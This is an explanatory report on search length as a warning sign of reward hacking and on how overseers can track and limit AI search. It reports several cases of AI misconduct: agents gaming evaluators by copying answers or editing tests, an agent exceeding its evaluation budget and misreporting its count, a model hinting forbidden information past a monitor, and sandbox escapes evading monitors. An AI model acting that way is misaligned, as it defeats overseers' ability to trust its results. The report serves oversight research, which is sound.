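Their mathematical model divides tasks into easy and hard. Llama 3.1 8B had an 87% chance of writing a correct program on the easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and a 13% chance on the hard ones. The tests accepted about a quarter of wrong programs. These values imply that about 16% of first-attempt passes are wrong, rising to 42% of second-attempt passes and 58% of third-attempt passes, so with tests this weak, even one failure before a pass is a substantial warning that the passing program is wrong.

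Such errors can make further attempts harmful overall. Stroebl and colleagues found that if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing is free. A weak model also can't always match a strong one by trying more often. If only 80% of its accepted programs are correct, even with unlimited attempts, it can't match a model that is right 85% of the time on the first attempt.

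Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the false positives and found mostly ordinary mistakes, such as faulty logic, missed edge cases and slow code. A pass after many attempts is therefore a sign that the program may be wrong, but much weaker evidence that it exploits the tests.

Later studies of mathematical reasoning found different results when search was scaled up. Yu et al. (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used an evaluator to choose which partial solutions to continue. This method beat repeated independent sampling when there were few samples, but eventually did worse as the number grew. The evaluator misranked solutions and sometimes discarded every valid one, especially on difficult or unfamiliar problems. But Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found that performance kept improving when they scaled up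 random sampling and had the model verify its own answers.

These results may differ because some evaluators were more reliable than others. In the example with easy and hard tasks, if the evaluator accepted a wrong answer only once in 100,000 attempts, an answer that passed after fifty failures would be wrong about 1% of the time instead of 91%.

### Search length as an alarm

A developer could flag every output from a long search as possible reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, 26.4% of kernel tasks counted as reward hacking after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100, which gives a rough idea of how well this might work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 separate 10-step runs and 1,000 separate 100-step runs, with those rates of reward hacking, and flags all the 100-step runs.

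| | Hacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, not flagged | 264 | 736 |
| 100 steps, flagged | 578 | 422 |

The alarm flags 578 of 842 hacked runs (about 69%) and 422 of 1,158 clean ones (about 36%). Picking half the runs at random would flag about 50% of each group, so the alarm is better than chance, but more than four in ten of its warnings are false.

Its performance also depends on the mix of runs. With nine short runs for every long one, it would catch only about 20% of the hacked runs and wrongly flag 6% of the clean ones. If every run had 100 steps, it would flag them all, so it couldn't separate hacked runs from clean ones.

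In the balanced example, a hacked run is about 1.9 times as likely as a clean one to set off the alarm. If a developer thought an output had a 5% chance of being hacked, learning that it came from a long search would raise the estimate to about 9%.

Even this may overstate what a developer can learn from a run's length if they already know that the proxy score improved. The share of improvements that are false could be the same at both lengths, in which case knowing the length would tell the developer nothing more about that run.

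### Difficulty and model as common causes

Long runs can be associated with exploitation even if the extra steps don't cause it. In Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, models exploited the harder tasks more often, and successful honest runs also took longer on those tasks, with a median of 23 tool calls compared with 12 on the standard ones. A developer who mixed both kinds of task would find more exploitation where runs tended to be longer, but limiting the number of calls would not make the harder tasks easier to do honestly.

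Within a single task, an output that exploits the evaluator can take less search than an honest one. One task required the agent to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. In one run, o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two calls.

Suppose an agent exploits its evaluator on 10% of standard tasks and 30% of hard ones. Honest runs take 12 calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones, while exploits take 4 and 15. Across all tasks, 30% of the runs longer than 12 calls are exploits, compared with 10% of the others. But every run with 23 calls is honest, so a developer who applied the overall pattern to one of those runs would suspect it because of its length, when that length shows it is honest.

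Thaman also linked tasks into chains, where each step needs the results of earlier ones. Exploitation was rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. He attributes the jump to the tasks' structure, since agents can check their own work in the first four steps, but the grader scores the fifth on hidden data or other criteria that agents can't test.

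A comparison with simpler tasks supports this. At five steps, the average exploit rate was 8.1% in the main benchmark and 2.3% in chains of small, simple tasks, so chains of the same length can have very different rates. Longer chains also give an agent more opportunities to exploit. If each step carried a constant 1% risk, a two-step chain would contain an exploit about 2% of the time and a seven-step chain about 7%. But Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, too few to determine the shape of the curve precisely.

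Models differ in how long they work and how often they cheat, which can also create a misleading correlation between the two. If an honest model works quickly and a less honest one makes many attempts, there will be more cheating in long runs even if extra attempts don't affect how often either model cheats. Cheating rates varied widely between models in Gray Swan's tests, so knowing which model produced an output can be much more informative than knowing how long it worked.

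*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three coding agents. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, often made many small edits, while Gemini CLI often reasoned for a long time before writing anything. On problems with clear instructions, 20.7% of Claude Code's submissions used heuristics, which are partial solutions that might pass many tests without solving the general problem. Gemini CLI submitted none. Gabor and colleagues suggest that Claude's higher rate of misbehaviour may be explained by repeated reminders of failing tests and more opportunities to respond to them. That would be an effect of longer search, but the agents also used different models and software, so the comparison can't establish it.

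A developer could separate these causes by giving the same model the same tasks with randomly assigned step limits. Any difference in exploitation would then be due to the limits or to chance.

### Checking the output directly

EvilGenie also tested methods that look for exploitation itself. It contains 154 hard programming problems, which each agent had ten minutes to solve. Agents could read and edit the test files, so they could easily store the expected answers or change the tests. Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of catching this:

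- A language model judge read the problem and the submitted program.
- Held-out tests flagged programs that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test.
- A file check flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.

The table compares Gabor and colleagues' results with the illustrative length alarm. The judge's figures are for GPT-5 assessing submissions from Codex and Claude Code, and the figures for the other two checks also include those from Gemini CLI. Heuristic solutions count as clean here because Gabor and colleagues classify them separately from reward hacking.

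| Signal | Reward hacking caught | Clean submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Long search (illustration) | 69% | 36% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 83% | 1.0% |
| Held-out tests | 50% | 1.6% |
| Changes to test files | 7% | 1.1% |

The judge did best, but its 83% comes from only 12 cases, of which it caught 10. Both misses and two of its three false alarms came from nine ambiguous problems where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. People reviewed only the submissions that at least one method had flagged, plus a few others, so the count may leave out exploits that every method missed. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger and more complex programs.

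Held-out tests sometimes flagged honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. The tests also didn't catch some exploits, partly because an agent can store a few answers and still fail other visible tests. The file check caught one agent editing the test program, but it also raised five false alarms when Gemini CLI deleted the test program after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. The file check can't detect stored answers, because an agent can store them without changing a test file.

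These rates come from different tasks and definitions, so the table is only a rough comparison, but the gap between the judge and the length alarm is large. If an output has a 5% chance of being an exploit, a warning from a judge with GPT-5's error rates raises that to about 81%. Gabor and colleagues also cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, where detection missed the same share of exploits as GPT-5 but wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean runs. At those rates, a warning would still raise the chance to about 49%, compared with 9% for the length alarm.

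Search length could still be useful after the judge has found nothing wrong. With GPT-5's error rates on EvilGenie, a clean verdict lowers the chance of exploitation from 5% to about 0.9%. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to search length, learning that the output came from a long search raises that chance only to about 1.6%.

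## Can an overseer find out how much search was done?

An overseer can use the amount of search as a warning sign only if someone has recorded it. The overseer might be a customer, a regulator or a colleague of the person who ran the search, and often sees only the finished output. The table shows what three parties can usually learn, assuming a different organisation fills each role.

| Quantity | Developer who runs the search | Provider that rents out the model through an API | Outside auditor |
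|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates drawn | Yes | Sees the requests, but not which answers competed with each other | Only from others' records |
| Calls to the evaluator | Yes | Only if it hosts the evaluator | Yes, if the auditor runs the evaluator |
| Discarded attempts | Yes, if the developer saved them | Sees the text it generated, but not later edits or choices | Only from others' records |
| Training updates | Only for models it trained | Yes, for models it trained | Only from others' records |
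| KL divergence from a stored base model | Only with access to both models | Yes, if it kept the base model | Only with access to both models |
| Compute | On its own machines and bills | On its own servers | Only from others' records |

Suppose a developer uses a model through a provider's API to write 1,000 programs, then tests them on its own computers. The provider sees 1,000 requests but can't tell whether they are 1,000 candidates for one task or one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks. The developer can't see everything either. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how API services hide reasoning text and some of the model calls behind an answer. If the provider generated eight answers and returned the best, the developer would count only one candidate.

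### Counting calls to the evaluator

If the overseer runs the evaluator, anyone who wants a score has to request it from the overseer. The overseer can then count the requests without relying on anyone else's report, whichever search method the developer uses.

The number of calls also limits what a search can learn about the evaluator. An agent that knows nothing about a flaw can learn of it only from the evaluator's replies. Ten pass/fail replies can come in 1,024 sequences, so they can make the agent at most 1,024 times as likely to end up with an exploit as it would be with its best blind guess. A single reply that lists twenty pass/fail results separately can take over a million forms, so the overseer should record what each call returned as well as the number of calls.

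The count fails if the developer has a copy of the evaluator, because the developer can run the copy privately as often as it likes. A developer can also train an imitation of the evaluator on the scores it has received and search against that. In Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments, someone who controlled only the gold model would have counted the 100,000 comparisons it labelled but missed the later searches through up to 60,000 candidates, which used the proxies.

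### VeRO, a system that enforces a budget

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, describe a system that keeps this kind of record. A coding agent, the optimizer, tries to improve another agent's harness. VeRO controls the process as follows:

1. Each time the optimizer changes a file, VeRO saves a permanent snapshot of the harness.
2. To get a score, the optimizer submits a request that names a snapshot and the test samples to run.
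3. VeRO runs that snapshot, stores the results and subtracts the request from the budget.
4. When the budget runs out, VeRO refuses further requests.

VeRO also blocks access to the held-out test questions and prevents the optimizer from editing the evaluator.

Ursekar and colleagues ran an optimizer without these controls to find out whether written rules would be enough. They gave Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a set of difficult science questions and told it to run at most eight evaluations on the training questions and not to look at the test questions. It ran ten evaluations, covering nine different versions. In its tally, it acknowledged the nine versions but argued that counting one as "shared" kept it within budget. It also printed test questions with their correct answers.

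The conference summary of *VeRO* says that optimizers exceed their budgets without its guardrails. The evidence is one run in which a judge model flagged ten messages, but six of them concerned the same overrun. The extra evaluations probably made little difference to the result, since raising the budget from 2 to 32 evaluations in a separate experiment left held-out scores on these questions flat. The run is more useful as an example of poor record-keeping. The optimizer did not try to hide the evaluations, yet an overseer who relied on the optimizer's own summary would have recorded nine evaluations instead of ten.

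The optimizer also scored its first improved version on the held-out test set, then decided to try another version there to see if it did better. The instructions allowed it to see overall test scores, but using those scores to choose between versions makes the test set part of the search. An overseer should therefore count evaluations on the test set too.

VeRO's budget counts evaluator calls but not the optimizer's own computation. In a case study on programming tasks, Ursekar and colleagues compare two runs that were each limited to 178 samples. In one, the optimizer received earlier results as files, and in the other it requested them through tools.

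| | Results as files | Results through tools |
|---|---|---|
| Samples evaluated | 178 | 129 |
| Snapshots saved | 15 | 11 |
| Input tokens | 4.3 million | 3.5 million |
| Optimizer turns | 101 | 133 |
| Time | 6 h 54 min | 12 h 38 min |
| Optimizer's cost | $2.97 | $3.13 |

The run with files used more samples, snapshots and tokens, but the run with tools took more turns, time and money. The number of evaluator calls indicates total cost well in this case, because one pass through 89 samples costs about $180 and the optimizer's own work costs about $3. With a cheap test suite, most of the cost could come from computation that the call count leaves out.

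### Keeping the discarded attempts

If the developer has saved every attempt with its score, and not just a total count, an overseer can work out, without running anything again, what a shorter search would have produced. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) did this for evolutionary searches over programs in *Evolution or Illusion?* They ran 40 independent searches of 200 iterations for each combination of method and task and logged every score, so they could calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of searches or iterations.

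One task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finished as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked the schedule for duplicates but didn't check that it included every transaction. In two of the 40 searches with one method, the winning program scheduled only one transaction. Its score was more than four times any earlier result.

By those figures, a developer who had run only one of the 40 searches, chosen at random, would have had a 5% chance of finding this exploit. Running ten would have raised the chance to 44%, and running twenty to 76%. An overseer who received only the winning program and the number 40 couldn't calculate these probabilities.

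Records of discarded attempts can also expose selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. To check for selection after the fact, a judge receives the finished paper and the code and logs of every attempted experiment. Among other things, the judge looks for cases where the system ran several experiments and reported only the one with the best test score, which the finished paper alone would not reveal.

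### What a complete log can still miss

Some search may happen inside the model's own computation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for mathematics. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI had tested could only solve problems that would take those students up to about 6 minutes.

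OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better base models and some changes in their architecture, so it will probably keep growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

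An overseer can't tell whether such a model rejected several approaches or went straight to the right one. But the model gets no replies from the evaluator while it computes, so the count of calls to the evaluator still covers everything the model learned from it during the task. The count doesn't protect against flaws in the evaluator that the model already knew about.

A system like VeRO has to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what it can do. The budget limit is only as reliable as that sandbox, because an agent that escapes could run the evaluator without adding to the count. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with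 its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of test episodes in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Search that ended before the log began is easier to overlook. Earlier training and prompt revision have lasting effects on a model's weights and instructions, and a harness can carry the effects of search from one model to another. Ursekar and colleagues optimized the harness of a customer-service agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, then switched the model to GPT-4.1. The optimized harness raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.55 to 0.79, although they had not tested that model during the search. Someone who logged only the later use of GPT-4.1 would have recorded no search.

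Runs can also build on each other. If a developer runs ten sessions of eight evaluations, and each session starts from the best result of the previous one, the last log covers only eight of the eighty evaluations that led to the final result. An agent may also copy another agent's result. In Vaid's experiments, many agents copied cheats that had been accepted. An overseer can trace this history only if each output comes with a reference to the model, prompt and earlier work it started from, and those have their own logs.

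Someone can also hide a search by dividing it between accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account, which might look unremarkable. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that such companies also spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any single point. These campaigns collected data for training new models and weren't searches for a high-scoring output. But the same method would hide a search from an overseer who counted requests by account, and no single provider could count the requests that went to its competitors.

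### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows how much undisclosed search can matter. Visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site scores each model from these votes. The visitors are therefore the evaluator. A company that enters several versions of a model and publishes only the best score is running best-of-n on whole models.

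Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found companies doing this. They collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Meta's total was 43, counting variants on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The paper's conference version says that the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

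Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They used two of these models to measure the advantage of multiple entries. The same model entered twice under different names scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from noise. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

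Singh and colleagues also disagree with LMArena about the size of the advantage. They report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants to differ, and has nothing to do with the site's real scores. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people cast new votes. It added that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. LMArena has the better case on the simulation, but it doesn't explain in either reply how a visitor could have known that one score was the best of 27 and another came from a single variant.

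If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to label the resulting score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy still allows companies to test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately (Arena, 2026). It marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the model's release. New votes correct the score of a variant that was lucky, but not the score of one that appeals to a weakness in the voters. If people prefer flattering answers, a variant that won through flattery will keep winning with new voters.

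### Registering a search in advance

Medicine has a similar problem with selective reporting. If a company runs five trials of a drug and publishes the best one, readers can't correct for the other four because they don't know about them. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally required researchers to enter a trial in a public registry before the first patient joins. Readers can then notice when a trial's results never appear or when the researchers report a different outcome from the one they registered.

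Arena already treats public models in a similar way. Once it starts testing one, it finishes the test and publishes the score. But a company can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. They also propose a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time.

Before a search, a developer could register the evaluator, the budget and the rule for choosing the winner, then attach an automatic log afterwards. It can't list every candidate in advance, because later candidates may depend on earlier ones. However, a search is easier to hide than a clinical trial, which takes months or years and involves many patients and doctors. A developer could search through a thousand programs overnight, register a search the next morning and submit the winner as its first attempt.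 Registration is therefore much more convincing if the overseer gives access to the evaluator only after the developer has registered.

### Can the output alone show how much search there was?

For best-of-n, an output carries information about the amount of search only through its score. Suppose an auditor has the base policy and the evaluator, and finds that an output scores higher than 99% of the base policy's outputs for the same prompt. The most likely number of candidates is about 100, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to nearly 370, so one output gives only a rough estimate.

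Many outputs would give a much better estimate. Let u again be the share of the base policy's outputs that score below the winner. For continuous scores, the average of log(1/u) is 1/n, as in the derivation of the KL formula. An auditor could therefore estimate n by dividing the number of winners by the sum of their log(1/u) values. With 100 winners from searches of equal length, the standard error would be about 10% of n.

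Ranking an output against new samples from the auditor's base policy would take a lot of compute, because ranking the winner of a thousand candidates requires well over a thousand new samples for each prompt. It would also measure how strongly someone selected the outputs, not what method they used. A model trained to imitate its own best-of-1,000 outputs would give the same result while generating only one sample per prompt, and so might an honest model that was better than the auditor's base policy.

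There seems to be no published method for estimating from an output alone how many candidates it beat. The closest is probably PALACE, which estimates the length of hidden reasoning from the prompt and the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduced it to check API providers' bills. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, object that the same prompt and answer can result from reasoning of very different lengths, so the method has to tolerate large deviations. They also show that a provider can raise the estimate just by rewording the answer. Counting discarded candidates would be even harder, because the winning answer need not depend on them.

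### The incentive to under-report

API providers charge by the token, so they have a reason to exaggerate how much computation they did. *CoIn* (2025) proposed that a trusted outside auditor check the hidden reasoning, and reported catching up to 94.7% of inflated counts. But Hoque and colleagues found ways to inflate the counts by an average of 1,469% without detection. They say this is possible because the audited company supplies the evidence, and they recommend evidence it doesn't control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran or a third party that repeats the computation.

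If a high search count brings closer scrutiny, developers have an incentive to under-report it. This may be even easier than over-reporting, since a developer only has to leave some attempts out. Cryptography can prove that nobody has altered a log since a certain date, but not that the log was complete to begin with.

An overseer can check a developer's account of its search against the bill for running the model, which the supplier has no reason to understate. If the developer reports ten candidates of about 2,000 tokens each but paid for two million output tokens, the overseer can ask what the other 1.98 million were for. This check doesn't work if the developer ran the model on its own machines, and an honest developer may have used the extra tokens for something else.

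A developer can also keep the count low without lying. It could train the model for longer and draw fewer candidates, search against an imitation of the evaluator, or start from the winner of an earlier project. Each lowers the count the overseer sees, but none necessarily makes exploitation less likely. Scrutiny based on that count would also fall hardest on developers with complete records, since one that logged all 1,000 attempts would look worse than one that deleted 990 of them.

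## What should an overseer do when much search lies behind an output?

An overseer who learns that an output came from a long search can trust the output's score less or check the output again. An overseer who can still influence the search can also limit it or change the rule that selects the output.

| Response | When to apply it | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount the score | After the search | A complete record of trials, and errors that behave like luck | Rejects real but modest improvements |
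| Limit or soften the search | Before it starts | Some outputs with known true value, or a base policy that rarely does harm | Gives up what more search would have found |
| Select cautiously | When picking the winner | A measure of how unfamiliar each output is, or several evaluators | Passes over good outputs that look unusual |
| Check more | After the search | A test that the search has never used | Time, money and false alarms |

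### Discounting the score

Investors had this problem before language models existed. An analyst can test thousands of trading strategies on past prices and report the best one, which probably did well by luck. Investors usually measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed correcting this ratio for the number of strategies tried.

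They first estimate the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which also determined the size of the optimizer's curse. The deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability that shows how clearly the observed ratio exceeds SR₀, given the length of the record and the shape of the distribution of returns. Analysts often require a value of at least 0.95.

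*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of AI trading models, had 545 recorded trials and 139 days of test results when it evaluated its main strategies. That put SR₀ for one of those strategies at 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, far above what any of the study's portfolios achieved. Further trials raise SR₀ slowly. With 1,620 trials over the same number of days, it would be about 0.29 per day.

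The correction means that honest work needs much more data to pass. Suppose a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and performs exactly that well. It needs about 11 years of returns to reach 0.95 if it's the only strategy the analyst tried, and about 70 years if it's the best of a hundred.

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the correction to language models that search for trading strategies. The system recorded every strategy it evaluated, so the count didn't depend on anyone's memory. None of the models' strategies survived the full evaluation, although simple passive investments did. Gençay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed the deflation test easily, because deflation corrects for luck and this strategy's score came from a flaw in the evaluator. The remedy was to stop strategies from using future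 prices.

In a second study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay applied the bar during the search, and a strategy counted as a discovery only if it cleared the bar. Of 37 searches with the bar, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 without it reported a strategy. On later data, the selected strategies' returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero in every group, so the bar mostly prevented false claims. A version that stopped searching once the bar had stayed above the best result for a while reached the same outcome after eight or nine trials instead of about a hundred.

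A search can also exploit the bar by adding mediocre trials. Each one raises the trial count N by one but reduces the variance V, and the second effect is larger. If an agent with a hundred trials adds another hundred that all score the average, the bar falls by about 23%. Gençay proposes setting a minimum for V or never letting the bar fall. Similar trials cause another problem. A hundred trials in these searches amounted to only six to eight independent ones, and counting them as seven would lower the bar by about 45% if V stayed the same.

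A similar correction can work for AI outputs if the evaluator's errors are random and someone knows how large they are. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a prompt on 400 questions, and every version has a long-run accuracy of 50% on such questions. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the best version will get about 56% by luck, or somewhat less because all the versions face the same questions. The developer can reasonably ignore any score below that. But a version with access to the answers will score 100%, which is above the threshold however many versions the developer tried.

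With a reward model or a fixed test suite, most errors recur when the output is scored again, and nobody knows how large they are among the highest scorers. An overseer therefore has no sound basis for discounting a score by the number of trials. Even if the developer knows how reliable each score is, the right correction for the winner of a best-of-n search doesn't depend on n, as in Dawid's paradox.

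### Limiting or softening the search

A developer who has measured true value for some outputs can choose a limit from the data. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, does this in three steps:

1. Collect outputs with both a proxy score and a true value, for example from a stronger but more expensive judge.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1.
3. Find the n at which one more candidate would no longer raise expected true value.

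For best-of-n, the last step is to find the n at which the average of true value × (1 + n log u) × u^(n − 1) is zero.

Suppose outputs ranked between the 50th and 99th percentiles are good and all others are bad. If the highest-ranked of n candidates is returned, the chance that it is good is 0.99^n − 0.5^n. This chance peaks at 93% with six candidates and falls to 37% with a hundred.

HedgeTune can also keep n fixed and soften the selection. In soft best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0, the score has no influence, and with a very large λ, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested both versions on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using a larger reward model's scores as true value. Tuning found settings near the peak when true value rose and then fell. When the proxy was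 misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which is equivalent to no search.

The calibration data need to include the outputs that a long search would find. In the example above, 100 labelled outputs have a 37% chance of containing none from the top 1%. The data would then show no decline, and the method would set no limit. A developer can reduce this risk by scoring many outputs with the evaluator and then obtaining true values mainly for the top scorers.

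An overseer can use a quantilizer without knowing the true values of outputs. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as an alternative to AI systems that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as picking at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions that a person might take. No action is then more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if actions can do harm that the score leaves out, and this harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

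Suppose one output in a million would do $1 million of damage and the rest would do none. The base policy's expected damage is $1 per output, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected damage of at most $100 per output. A system that always picks the top-ranked output could do $1 million of damage every time.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. But under the same limit, a quantilizer's output scores higher on the proxy on average. With a limit of 100 times, its output is at the 99.5th percentile of the proxy score on average, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100.

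The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If agents have just seen a teammate's cheat accepted, their ordinary behaviour already includes cheating at a high rate, and multiplying that rate by 1/q gives no useful limit. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly at repeated decisions. With ten decisions in a row and q = 0.1 each time, a harmful sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

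A developer who can't limit the policy's behaviour may limit something easier to count, such as prompt edits. Wahi warns that this is only analogous to a KL penalty, because limiting edits doesn't directly control how much the outputs change.

### Restricting optimization over many steps

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) restrict what reinforcement learning can reinforce rather than how long it runs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also strengthens the earlier actions that made it possible. An agent can therefore learn to weaken the evaluator in one step and exploit that weakness in a later one.

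MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to maximize only the immediate reward for each action. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing how the action turns out. This resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents, applied to training.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests that its programs could easily pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on held-out ones. Both versions received the same feedback, so the difference came from which actions the later reward could reinforce.

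In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor failed to notice. The MONA model didn't learn to hint, but the hints came back when they replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of loan decisions made by a frozen copy of the model.

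MONA doesn't help with one-step exploits, such as a program that stores the expected answers. It also prevents a model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They see it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

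### Selecting cautiously

A developer can still draw many candidates but distrust scores that the evaluator has little basis for. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that one such method, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows, whereas best-of-n can.

One method penalizes chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead of KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely an output has become, while χ² depends on that factor itself, so it penalizes large increases much more heavily. Limiting χ² also limits the evaluator's error. If the evaluator's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base policy's outputs is ε, its average error on the new policy's outputs is at most ε × √(1 + χ²). For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, χ² is 99, so the average error is at most 10ε.

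Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this approach is too conservative because it treats all unusual outputs alike. They instead estimate how unfamiliar each output is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's score. Calculating this penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answer.

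They trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on two harder benchmarks. The table shows peak accuracy over all search lengths, then accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Benchmark | Reward model only | Reward model with caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
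| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked best. That is a success for caution, but it also means the reward model was a very poor evaluator there. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required final line.

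A network that predicted the activations more accurately gave worse results because it predicted them well even for unfamiliar answers. A penalty for unfamiliarity also can't detect an exploit that looks familiar. It would make matters worse with Wahi's evaluator B, which gives its top score to a common but worthless output.

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning that an output may exploit one of them. The developer then gives each output the lowest score it received from any model, or its average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues found that combining scores in these ways reduced overoptimization. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

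Ensembles of reward models can't eliminate exploitation, partly because their members can share errors. Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain exploit. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it in only one of 100,000 cases. But if all five were trained on the same preference data, and those data lead them to make the same mistake in 5% of cases, the ensemble fails at least 5% of the time. Adding a sixth model trained on the same data wouldn't help much.

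### Checking more as the search grows

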